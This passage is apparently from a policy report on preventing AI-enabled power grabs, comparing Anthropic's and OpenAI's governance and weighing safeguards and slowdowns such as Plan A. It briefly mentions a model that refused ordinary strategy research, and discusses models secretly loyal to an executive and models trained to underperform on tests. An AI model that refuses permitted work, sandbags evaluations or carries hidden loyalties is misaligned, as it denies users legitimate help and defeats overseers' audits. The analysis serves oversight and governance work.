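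No single founder controls the 50.1%. If most of the founders cannot agree, their votes follow those of the Class A holders (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). While all seven founders remain, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, needs three others to agree with him to direct the founders' vote. The arrangement ends only once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days. If Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, were two of the last three founders, they would form a majority and could direct the founders' vote together.

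The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). To stop Amodei from misusing a model, the trustees would have to learn about it and then either persuade the directors to act or replace the directors they had elected. The board could then dismiss him or tell staff to cut off his access. None of this appears to require a court or a vote of all shareholders, so it might take only days.

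The trustees are more likely to fail at the first step, because they depend on other people to tell them what is happening. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the heads of a health charity and a national security think tank. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That may be less of a drawback for preventing a power grab, because the trustees could recognise an executive who was evading the board if someone else could explain the technical evidence.

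Vacancies could also weaken the trust. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust had filled only three of its four board seats in early October. At the time, the chief executive could break ties. If the three directors chosen by the trust had voted to restrain Amodei and the other three had disagreed, he might have been able to decide the matter himself. The trust can fill the empty seat, and the tie-breaking rule may no longer apply, because loops expected Anthropic to change its charter when it went public.

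The founders also influence the trust's side of the structure. They helped choose the first trustees, although trustees now elect their successors. Daniela Amodei chairs the board and sits on its nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The board's safety and risk committee is more independent. The trust selected both of its members: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

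Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This gives staff real power, but that power may not last. If only current employees hold Class E votes and AI replaces most of them, the founders will need to persuade fewer people to overrule the trust.

### OpenAI's foundation and November 2023

OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for his return. Altman was back four days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

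The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it quickly, but could not make the decision last. An independent review later found that the dispute came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about AI safety, so the episode does not show how staff would respond to a power grab. The directors also gave employees little explanation, and might have won more of them over with a log showing serious misuse.

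Once AI does most of the work, employees will have less power to block decisions by threatening to quit. That could help a board that wants to dismiss a popular chief executive, but the dismissal could be meaningless if the AI keeps obeying the person dismissed. To prevent this, the board's decision would have to cancel the chief executive's security keys automatically, and the AI systems would have to take instructions only from a replacement the board had confirmed.

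OpenAI has since changed its structure. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety standards. Otherwise, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

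The foundation has broader power over directors than Anthropic's trust does, but it is less separate from the company because many people sit on both boards. Two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and can observe the commercial board without voting. The agreement could also change. An observer quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it to help the company sell shares to the public.

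### What each could stop within a week

| Action | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | The board could forbid it | The safety committee could halt it |
| The chief executive's secret use of an internal model | The board could stop it, but only if someone told the directors | The same, and the safety committee might be able to tighten the procedures |
| A chief executive defying the board | The board could dismiss him, if enough directors agreed | The board could dismiss him, as it did in 2023 |
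| The government ordering the company to remove its checks | The board could refuse and sue | The board could refuse and sue |

OpenAI has a clearer rule for releases than Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker he had seen no explicit requirement that Anthropic's managers defer to the board on releases. But a chief executive attempting a power grab would have little reason to release the model, so the second row matters more.

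In that case, the directors of either company could meet within a day and vote to cut off access, but they might take months to find out that they needed to. An auditor who could read the logs and call the directors directly would remove most of that delay.

Neither board could overrule the government. In 2026 a court took 27 days to block President Trump's ban on Anthropic's technology, so even a successful lawsuit would probably take longer than a week. Before the court ruled, the company's directors would have to decide whether to disobey the president.

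## Safeguards that work at either speed

Directors deciding whether to defy a president would be in a stronger position if other safeguards were already working. Nobody knows whether takeoff will last months or years, so the best safeguards are those that would help in both cases. They have to meet four conditions:

- People can install them now.
- They act within days, without a new political decision.
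- They keep their value for ten years.
- The leader they check cannot remove them quietly.

A safeguard's ability to act within days matters most in a fast takeoff, when Tarn's opponents have about five months. In a slow takeoff, Tarn has years to weaken a safeguard, so durability matters most. Removing a safeguard in public would at least warn everyone else.

Six proposals come close to passing this test. None of them is enough alone, partly because each removes a different delay.

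### Regular reports on internal AI

Each leading company would report to an outside body what its best internal model can do, how much of its research is done by AI, and any high-stakes uses, such as retraining a model for a ministry. California already requires incident reports, but companies file them only after something has gone wrong.

*Attaching requirements to model releases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, favors reports on a fixed schedule, such as quarterly, over reports with each new product. The reports would become more frequent if AI made research much faster. Companies could also have to describe an unreleased model if it was substantially more capable than those on sale and had been used internally for a set period. This requirement would cover the model Tarn reserves for ten people.

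If AI progress were ten times faster, a company would make as much progress in about nine days as it now makes in three months. The outside body would then need a report about every nine days to be as well informed as it would be with quarterly reports now. A version of a Massachusetts bill that Anthropic supported in 2026 required independent tests only every six months, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). In the one-year takeoff, Tarn's whole five-month window could fall between two tests.

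The reports also need enough detail for outsiders to check them. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an analyst who could not tell from OpenAI's published tests whether its o1-preview model met the company's own definition of high risk. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests giving auditors the same kind of access as privileged employees.

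Disclosure could help rivals and spies. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* calls for more oversight of unreleased models but warns that adversaries desperately want to steal them. The reports could describe what a model does and who uses it without explaining how the company built it, and the outside body could keep them confidential. An international deal might open up the research itself, but a warning system doesn't require that. Rivals might still learn from a leak that some capability was possible and work harder to reach it. That would harm national security more than it would harm efforts to prevent power grabs, because a domestic rival that catches up can restrain the leader.

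Over ten years, the outside body could lose its budget or its independence. If it belonged to the executive branch, a president working with Tarn could bury its findings. Sending the same reports to a legislative committee with members from several parties would make the findings harder to bury.

In a fast takeoff, the main weakness of regular reports is that they don't stop anyone. If Tarn's lead came to light in month 2 instead of month 5, the window would grow from five months to eight, but the government would still need 24. In the ten-year takeoff, a report at the end of year 1 would leave seven years, which is ample time. Regular reports therefore pass the test as a way to notice danger, but something else is needed to stop it.

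### Selling whatever the company uses

Cotra proposes that AI companies should have to let anyone buy any model they use internally. Tarn's inner circle could then use the company's best model only if their opponents could buy it too. A third party would check that Tarn wasn't hiding a better one.

This rule would matter more the faster AI improved. *Model access for third-parties*, another forum post, uses figures from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to show what outside researchers would lose from a delay. The table shows how many times faster software research would go with AI's help, using dates from one projected fast takeoff.

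| Date | Insiders with the newest model | Outsiders three months behind | Outsiders six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | About 2 | About 1.5 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

In June 2028, insiders have an advantage of a factor of about 1.4 over outsiders who are three months behind. Less than a year later, the same delay gives them a factor of about 20. According to the post, these figures probably overstate the gap, because many outsiders would be doing work that AI speeds up less than it speeds up software research.

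Delays of this length already happen. Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment*. The public first got a model of the same class 15 weeks later.

A company could also obey the rule in name only by charging a prohibitive price, limiting how much each customer may use, or adding safeguards that do not apply to its own staff. In a comment on the post about model access, a Forethought researcher complained that Claude Fable had often refused to help with ordinary strategy research. A useful rule would therefore have to cover prices, usage limits and safeguards as well as the release date.

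Even with a good rule, Tarn would own more chips than most of its customers and could run far more copies of the model. Customers would also depend on Tarn to keep the service running. If the model were secretly loyal to Tarn's chief executive, selling it widely would spread that loyalty but would also give more people a chance to discover it.

The most serious objection to wider access is that it spreads dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project accepts that delaying a release probably reduces misuse for weeks or months. It is unsure whether this holds over the next one to five years, because early releases also help more people understand the risks and prepare. It considers biological attacks harder to defend against than hacking, but thinks models can refuse dangerous biological requests without hampering defenders much.

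A company could therefore sell a model that refuses to help design pathogens. If the model was too dangerous to sell even with those refusals, Cotra's rule would stop the company from using it internally too. That would be a severe restriction, but it would prevent companies from keeping a dangerous model for a few insiders.

Customers could also use the model to speed up their own AI research, which the AI Futures Project thinks may be the biggest drawback. This would shrink the leader's advantage but could make takeoff faster. Cotra notes that a closer race leaves companies less room to work on keeping AI under control. A variant in the AI Futures Project's proposals would limit companies to using models at least nine months old for AI research. The public would then probably get each model before companies used it to help build the next one.

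Governments have been moving the other way. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* describes an American executive order that gives some agencies access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. In a fast takeoff, officials would have their strongest reasons to suspend Cotra's rule when it mattered most. In a slow one, companies would usually want to sell their best models anyway, so the rule would burden them less but also change less. It passes the test only if auditors can find every model in use, because customers won't notice that a company is withholding a model they have never heard of.

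### AI that obeys the law

Cotra also proposes training models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that stop the chief executive from secretly retraining them. Such a model could refuse an illegal order in seconds, but checking that the company trained it that way is slow.

Suppose companies build 20 generations of models during takeoff, and auditors need three weeks to examine each one for secret loyalties. If takeoff lasts ten years, a new generation arrives every six months and the auditors can keep up. If it lasts one year, a new generation arrives about every two and a half weeks, and checking all 20 would take 60 weeks, longer than the takeoff. Companies would have to wait for the auditors or use models that nobody outside had checked.

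A slow takeoff gives auditors enough time, but it also lets a leader change the law. AI that simply obeyed the law might have helped Hitler's cabinet, which ruled under an act of parliament. Forethought lists other open questions, including which laws the AI should follow and how it should decide whether an action would probably break one. A narrower rule would forbid government AI from helping anyone undermine the constitutional order. This rule should last longer than one tied to ordinary statutes, but it is harder to write tests for.

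Law-following AI works as a safeguard at either takeoff speed only if auditors have checked the models and the law still limits the leader. It is most useful in the systems a government already runs when takeoff begins.

### AI for courts, legislatures, auditors and journalists

If AI makes the executive branch faster, the people who oversee it will need AI too. Fisher (2025) argues in *Liberty by Design* that better laws will not restrain a government run by superintelligent AI unless oversight and enforcement also improve. Legislators and judges could use AI to oversee much more while people stay in charge.

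Forethought describes how this might work for government AI. Agencies would have to log their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records. Software would search the logs for suspicious behaviour and automatically alert a court or congressional committee cleared to see classified information. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, would get more capacity to examine national security systems. Journalists and civil society groups could use AI to track government contracts, emergency declarations and orders, and to systematically request official records.

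Overseeing AI systems could be easier in some ways than overseeing people, because AI systems often write out their reasoning and leave records that other AI systems can search. But oversight bodies need to start early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building and testing tools for collective decisions beforehand, and removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI.

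The benefit would be limited in a fast takeoff. If AI cut the fact-finding by Tarn's government from three months to a week, the whole response would still take about 21 months. AI could also help draft a law, but legislators would still have to agree on it. And in a fast takeoff, Tarn's own AI might be much better than anything the investigators could buy.

In a slow takeoff, 21 months would be quick enough. The bigger danger would be that courts and legislators came to depend on Tarn's AI, as the president depends on Apex's in Hadshar's story. Courts and legislators should use AI from several suppliers and regularly compare the answers. Forethought likewise thinks that tools that help citizens communicate and coordinate could matter a lot against gradual erosion but would not stop a sudden takeover with advanced weapons.

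Giving oversight bodies AI is cheap to start, and it is hard for the executive to take the AI away from another branch without a public fight. It works as a safeguard in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one it helps mainly if someone has already decided what to do.

### Several suppliers of military AI

If an army buys AI from several companies and divides control of it among several commanders, a plotter has more systems to take over. Rulers have long done something similar with people by setting up presidential guards and police forces that can oppose the regular army, a practice political scientists call counterbalancing.

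The political scientist Erica De Bruin tested whether counterbalancing works in *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), using data on security forces in many countries and 16 case studies. Coups against rulers who counterbalance are less likely to succeed. But counterbalancing does not reduce the number of attempts, and creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. She says it can also cause resentment in the armed forces and make a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war (Hamilton College, *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*). *Trading Coups for Civil War* (Powell, 2014) likewise finds that efforts to prevent coups generally raise the risk of civil war.

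De Bruin found that counterbalancing works mainly by giving some soldiers an incentive to resist a coup, and less by making it harder for forces to coordinate. Robots from different suppliers would lack that incentive because they have no careers or rival units to protect. Developers would have to train them to defend the constitutional order and not just stand aside, which again raises the difficulty of defining that order.

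Splitting the supply also gives little protection if one supplier is far ahead. A hundred drones from Tarn might defeat a thousand from its competitors, and the armed forces would have good military reasons to buy more from Tarn. If a new AI force were as dangerous in its first year as a new human one, that year could span an entire fast takeoff. Armed forces should therefore divide their suppliers and commands well before a takeoff begins.

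Using several suppliers is easier in a slow takeoff because competitors can stay close to one another in capability. But suppliers may merge or come to rely on the same underlying model. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* adds that using several suppliers reduces dependence on any one but blurs accountability. Having several suppliers can also help a military escape one supplier's limits, as the Pentagon showed in its dispute with Anthropic.

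American law leaves much of this to the executive. According to Forethought, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and officials could rescind it at any time. Congress could use the annual defence bill, which it has to pass anyway, to limit how much autonomous force one person may command. Divided supply would then work as a safeguard in a slow takeoff. In a fast one, it would help against a general who misused existing weapons, but not against a leading project that built better ones itself.

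### Powers that activate at a threshold

Tarn's government took 15 months to agree on a response, longer than it spent on the other two steps combined. Legislators could agree on one beforehand by passing a law that names a measurable level of AI progress and sets out what happens when a company reaches it.

For example, the law might apply once AI completed half of a company's research work with only high-level human supervision. The company would then have to report every nine days and open all its models to auditors. It could not supply new systems to ministries or the armed forces until auditors had approved them. These requirements would take effect without another vote. Anthropic put this share at 26% for its own research in August 2026, so there may not be much time to pass such a law.

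A badly chosen threshold would be useless against a power grab. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress and that Politico obtained in October 2026. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of deaths, injuries or damage on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic, and the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's controls. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

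That reporting deadline is fast enough, but Tarn could win over the ministries without injuring anyone. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, only the Commerce Department could, in effect, stop a model. A president allied with the company could tell the department not to.

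Thresholds based on computing power are easier to measure than thresholds based on what AI can do or how much research it carries out, but they go out of date sooner. California's law covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that training efficiency triples each year. At that rate, developers could match a model at the threshold in ten years with about one 59,000th of the computing power, and the law would not cover the new model. If progress were ten times faster, this would take one year.

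Companies could also game the measurements. Tarn might train its model to do badly in tests, or describe automated research as routine engineering. The AI Futures Project suggests keeping some tests secret, giving the model extra training on research tasks to reveal hidden ability, and having AI auditors look for signs that the company trained it to underperform. Legislators could use several measures and have the powers take effect when any one of them crosses its threshold. If a company failed to provide a measurement on time, the law could treat it as having crossed the threshold.

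Governments could misuse thresholds too. A rule that depends on a judgement of how risky a company is would let officials punish a company they disliked. Limits on computing power would affect all the leading companies equally, as the AI Futures Project points out. For the same reason, a published number is better than a phrase such as "serious and immediate danger". State attorneys general should also be able to enforce the rule, as they could have under the Massachusetts bill, so that no single official could block it.

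The law also needs people to apply it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a mandatory government test binds companies only as far as the testing agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. Because there are only about five leading companies, the paper suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than private ones.

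Suppose Tarn had to report every nine days, auditors with good AI needed a week to confirm that it had crossed the threshold, and officials needed another week to cut off its government contracts. The response would take at most 23 days, well within the five-month window. These times are invented, and the example assumes that Tarn's systems are still replaceable. But it shows that reports, AI for auditors and threshold powers are much more useful together, because each removes a delay that would make the other two too slow.

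Threshold powers therefore work at both speeds if legislators choose a good measure, review it regularly and fund the people who apply it. The greatest danger is a late or false measurement in a fast takeoff, and a decade of lobbying to raise the threshold in a slow one.

### A check against five scenarios

*The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, is a useful check on these safeguards because the think tank did not design it to test them. Its five scenarios, each with two endings, vary how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is. The check is only partly independent, because Tom Davidson and two members of the AI Futures Project commented or advised on it. Because the scenarios are stories, they can reveal a gap in a safeguard but not show how likely it is.

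In the Take-off scenario, the leading company keeps its newest model for internal use and releases an open model that is five months out of date. The president later worries about the company's power and asks its chief executive to release the internal model. The chief executive resists until the model persuades him. Regular reports would have informed the president earlier, and Cotra's rule would have made the request unnecessary.

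The same story supports the objection about dangerous capabilities. In it, terrorists remove the safeguards from a Chinese company's open model and use it to plan a biological attack. They could do this because they had the model itself, which nobody can recall or monitor. Cotra's rule only requires a company to sell access, so the company could still refuse requests and cut off customers.

The safeguards would work less well in the Arms Race scenario, where the American government and the leading companies run a secret project known to 200 people, and hearings in Congress reveal very little. Reports to the executive branch would be worthless because it already knows about the project. Officials would also exempt the project from any duty to sell its models. Only reports to legislators with the right clearances, or powers that someone outside the executive could activate, would have much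 chance of working.

In one ending of the slower Big AI scenario, a few companies openly sell their models and European businesses come to depend on them. The companies then hint that they might leave Europe if regulators don't relent. Cotra's rule does not help, since everyone already has access to the models. It would help more if businesses, courts and regulators had alternative suppliers.

In the Diplomacy scenario, the United States and China agree to stop companies from releasing more capable models but let them keep developing and using such models internally. This is almost the opposite of what Cotra proposes. The agreement prevents some misuse, but in one ending it also leaves outside researchers without access to the systems they need to study.

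Regular reports hold up best across the scenarios, provided they reach people outside the executive branch. Cotra's rule depends most on the circumstances.

### How the safeguards compare

The table assumes the six proposals are in place before takeoff begins. Its other rows cover safeguards that already exist or that people could use once they noticed a danger.

| Safeguard | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
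|---|---|---|
| Regular reports to outside bodies | Give a warning but stop nothing alone | Work if several institutions receive them |
| Sale of internal models | Most valuable, but governments may suspend it | Changes less, and buyers may become dependent |
| Law-following AI | Works for models that auditors have checked | Weakens if a leader changes the law |
| AI for oversight bodies | Speeds up fact-finding but not agreement | Works if the suppliers are independent |
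| Several military suppliers | Fails if one supplier is far ahead | Works while suppliers stay separate |
| Threshold powers | Work if measurement and enforcement are ready | Work if legislators keep the threshold current |
| Limits on use written into statute | Work if someone can see and stop a breach | Last until a public repeal or a failure to enforce them |
| Company pledges | Leaders can drop them in a day | Competition wears them down |
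| Multi-party access control | Works in minutes if approvers are independent | Weakens if leaders choose the approvers or AI replaces them |
| Company boards and trusts | Can act in days if someone informs them | Leaders may gain influence over members |
| Antitrust | Too late, except for some urgent orders | Helps if officials start early |
| New legislation | Usually too late unless the danger is obvious | Often fast enough, but open to lobbying |
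| Courts | Can block a public order in weeks | Have time for complex cases, if they stay independent |
| Emergency executive orders | Fast, but can help a president seize power | The same risk, with more time for courts to respond |
| Incident reports | Quick, but miss most deliberate misuse | The same gap, unless legislators close it |
| Whistleblowers | May reveal a plot, but nobody can rely on it | Become fewer as AI replaces staff |
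| Public resistance | Can work in hours against an open attempt | Weakens as AI replaces workers and soldiers |
| Elections | Almost always too late | Work while they remain fair |

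## How a deliberate slowdown would work

In a fast takeoff, antitrust cases, new laws and elections would usually come too late. Governments can shorten legal procedures only so far, but they could also lengthen takeoff by making companies improve AI more slowly. A takeoff that would have lasted one year might then last five or ten, which could give these safeguards time to work.

### Three levers

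A government can slow software progress by limiting the computing power that goes into research, the use of AI to do the research, or the resulting growth in capability.

A government could limit capability research by telling companies how to divide their computing power. In one version from the AI Futures Project, at least 70% would serve outside customers and at least 25% would go to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety work. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would then be paying for research that its competitors could also use. The group still expects some safety work to make models more capable, and counts this as another 5% for capability research.

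Reserving 100% of compute for customers would amount to a pause. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order one today with little preparation. Companies could keep selling their existing models, and their staff could keep finding cheaper ways to run them.

The second way to slow takeoff is to limit automated research. A rule against using models less than nine months old for AI research, for example, has more effect the faster takeoff would otherwise be. Someone who doubts that AI will soon speed up its own development should therefore expect the rule to delay progress only a little.

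The third lever is to limit capability growth itself. Regulators would test each company's best internal model and order the company to slow down if its scores rose too fast. A related idea is to limit risk, for example to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, as estimated by outside assessors. Companies with safer methods could then move faster, but the limit would depend on the assessors' judgement.

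| Limit on | What slows down | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for research | Experiments, training and the work of AI researchers | Sales of existing models and human research |
| Automated research | The loop in which new AI builds the next AI | Human research and research with older models |
| Capability growth | Progress that the tests measure | Progress that the tests miss |

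The levers also slow AI progress at different stages. According to the AI Futures Project, fixed shares of computing power produce most of their delay while AI is still relatively weak. The limit on automated research does more at higher levels of capability. This favours the limit here, because a company like Tarn becomes dangerous late in takeoff.

### Plan A, step by step

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is the fullest proposal for a slowdown. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and their coauthors call the proposal Plan A and stress that it is a recommendation, not a prediction. They fear that without it, even if companies learn to control superintelligence, a tiny group would command the world's only superintelligent AI for some months.

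In the scenario, AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 American presidential election, and in 2029 the new president offers China a deal. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, China might accept because it shares American worries about losing control of AI and because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

The two countries first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. This is feasible because only a few companies design such chips and few factories can make them. Inspectors then trace existing chips through customer records and the huge amounts of electricity that large data centres use. This would locate an estimated 98.5% of them.

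The chips go to data centres that both sides can inspect. Some of these centres only serve customers, whose conversations stay private. Slow connections between the chips would make these centres very inefficient for training. Research and training happen in other centres, where inspectors from several countries check that companies record and publish everything they do.

The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. The initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

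Publishing the research lets other companies copy the leaders' methods, so dozens of companies around the world catch up. It also makes secret loyalties harder to install, because outsiders can see how developers trained each model. In Tarn's case, people would know how capable its best model was without waiting for a journalist to find out.

From the early 2030s, the two governments set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. Each regulates its own companies and checks that the other does the same. In the mid-2030s they stop raising the ceiling once AI matches top human experts, a level it would otherwise have reached in 2030. Vast numbers of these AIs, kept in secure data centres and constantly monitored, then work on how to make superintelligence safe.

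Companies build superintelligence in 2040. Without the deal, they would have built it in 2030, according to the AI Futures Project. By 2040, governments have given trusted AI systems the final say over the most dangerous powers, such as launching nuclear weapons. People still make policy, but these systems would refuse to help with a coup.

The proposed slowdown would not last much longer than this, partly because treaties fail. Astral Codex Ten cites the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted barely two years. A hidden project using the missing 1.5% of chips might also reach an intelligence explosion after more than a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, dangerous AI will eventually need so little hardware that inspectors could not find it.

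### Why each side could destroy the other's data centres

Companies would keep building data centres during the slowdown. If the deal then collapsed, they could use all the new chips to race towards superintelligence. Tom Davidson calls this stockpile "dry tinder".

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that ten times as much computing power might make takeoff about three times as fast. After several years of building, the world might have 100 times as much computing power as when the deal began. A takeoff that would have lasted a year in 2029 would then last about five weeks, so a failed slowdown would leave the slow safeguards less time to work during takeoff than if there had been no slowdown.

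Under the proposal, each side would therefore be able to destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's new chips. Another option is to build in third countries, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that a rival could destroy them without killing anyone or attacking the owner's territory. If each side destroyed the other's new data centres, both would go back to roughly the computing power they had in 2029.

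Even then, the published research would remain public, and AI companies would keep any better algorithms they had learned. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) suggests studying a version that holds AI back mainly by limiting the number of chips, which would leave less in place to drive a fast takeoff and be easier to enforce.

### The authors' odds and their other plans

The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even if it did, there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together, these figures imply a 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids total catastrophe. The authors still prefer Plan A to the four alternatives they set out for the president.

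| Plan | What the United States does | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| D | Races as fast as it can | None |
| C | Uses up some of its lead over China on safety | Slows takeoff by a few months |
| B | Does the same, and also sabotages or otherwise holds back Chinese AI | Somewhat slower than C |
| A | Makes a verified deal with China to proceed slowly | Delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 |
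| S | Agrees with China to halt the development of new AI | Stops progress, probably for at least a few years |

Larsen lists other options that might compete with Plan A. Countries could limit their stocks of AI chips, as arms treaties limit missiles, or develop the most advanced AI in one international project and keep everyone else well behind it.

Plan A might also start too late. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, before the scenario's deal begins. The scenario uses a later date because Larsen's median for superintelligence is 2030. Kokotajlo also told Lawfare that he may regret leaving serious American regulation out of the scenario's early years, since China would be more likely to join a system that already existed.

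### What the United States could do alone

The SAFE AI Act, one of two proposals in Congress that would slow AI directly, would let a federal regulator limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the regulator might not have this power until July 2028, about five months before Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated AI research.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes further. Reason magazine reported in November that it would outlaw superintelligent AI, ban systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development. The magazine objected in its headline that the act would criminalise today's AI. Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which would apply the second lever in full.

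American law cannot bind companies in China. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months. It thinks China would need longer than that to catch up if American companies stopped, about a year, because Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models and algorithms. It therefore expects domestic limits to gain "at most a year or so", unless China adopts similar limits. An international agreement could gain years or even decades, but would take longer to set up.

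The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends that the American government immediately start using its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities, and start preparing ways to verify compliance. The AI Futures Project warns that without such preparation, an urgent deal might require each country to switch off most of its AI chips temporarily.

### The call to pace the frontier

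On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Senior executives were among the signatories, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

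On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei followed with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction. Eleven weeks later there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

The leaders made more specific proposals on 30 November. Amodei suggested that Congress could restrict automated research by requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested that Congress could let the government block training or releases. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Under their proposal, companies would have to prove their safeguards work before passing each threshold.

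Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. So companies can slow down without a law, but a company that delays for long risks falling behind its competitors. Investors also have a lot to lose, since Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the construction of AI infrastructure the most expensive bet of its kind in history.

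David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Big companies can afford the fixed costs of audits and assessments, but businesses that make many small custom models cannot. A law could avoid much of this problem by covering only the most capable models, though the leading companies would still influence which models it covered.

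### The antitrust exemption

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause in AI development. A court might treat an agreement between companies to develop AI more slowly as an illegal agreement not to compete, because customers would get better products later. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that the ban protected public safety.

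The companies have asked for an antitrust exemption, and they do face legal risk. Nine days after Amodei's first essay, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated a slowdown at their subscribers' expense. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

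An antitrust exemption is easiest to justify for cooperation that does little harm to customers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may stop companies from testing models together or sharing safety information, even when this is clearly beneficial. A company that loses a private antitrust suit owes triple damages, so its lawyers might advise against a joint pause that a court would eventually allow.

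Opponents of an antitrust exemption doubt that it is needed and question the motive for requesting it. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse and want rules for how companies hold safety talks until Washington provides leadership. One position in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a debate hosted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, was that existing law can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation. An exemption would also let the leading companies discuss how fast each may develop AI, which could help them hold back smaller rivals.

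Congress could avoid most of the problem by imposing the slowdown itself, since companies that obey the same statute have not made an agreement with one another. A statute would also bind companies that refused to join an agreement. Amodei made a similar point in November: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." The exemption is therefore mainly useful as a stopgap, in case takeoff begins before Congress passes such a statute.

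### How much delay the slow safeguards need

A five-year legal process can't finish within a one-year takeoff unless something stretches that takeoff more than fivefold. Even this is too optimistic, because it assumes that officials start on the first day and can still enforce a decision on the last. The general rule is:

required stretch = response time ÷ (length of takeoff without a slowdown × share of takeoff available)

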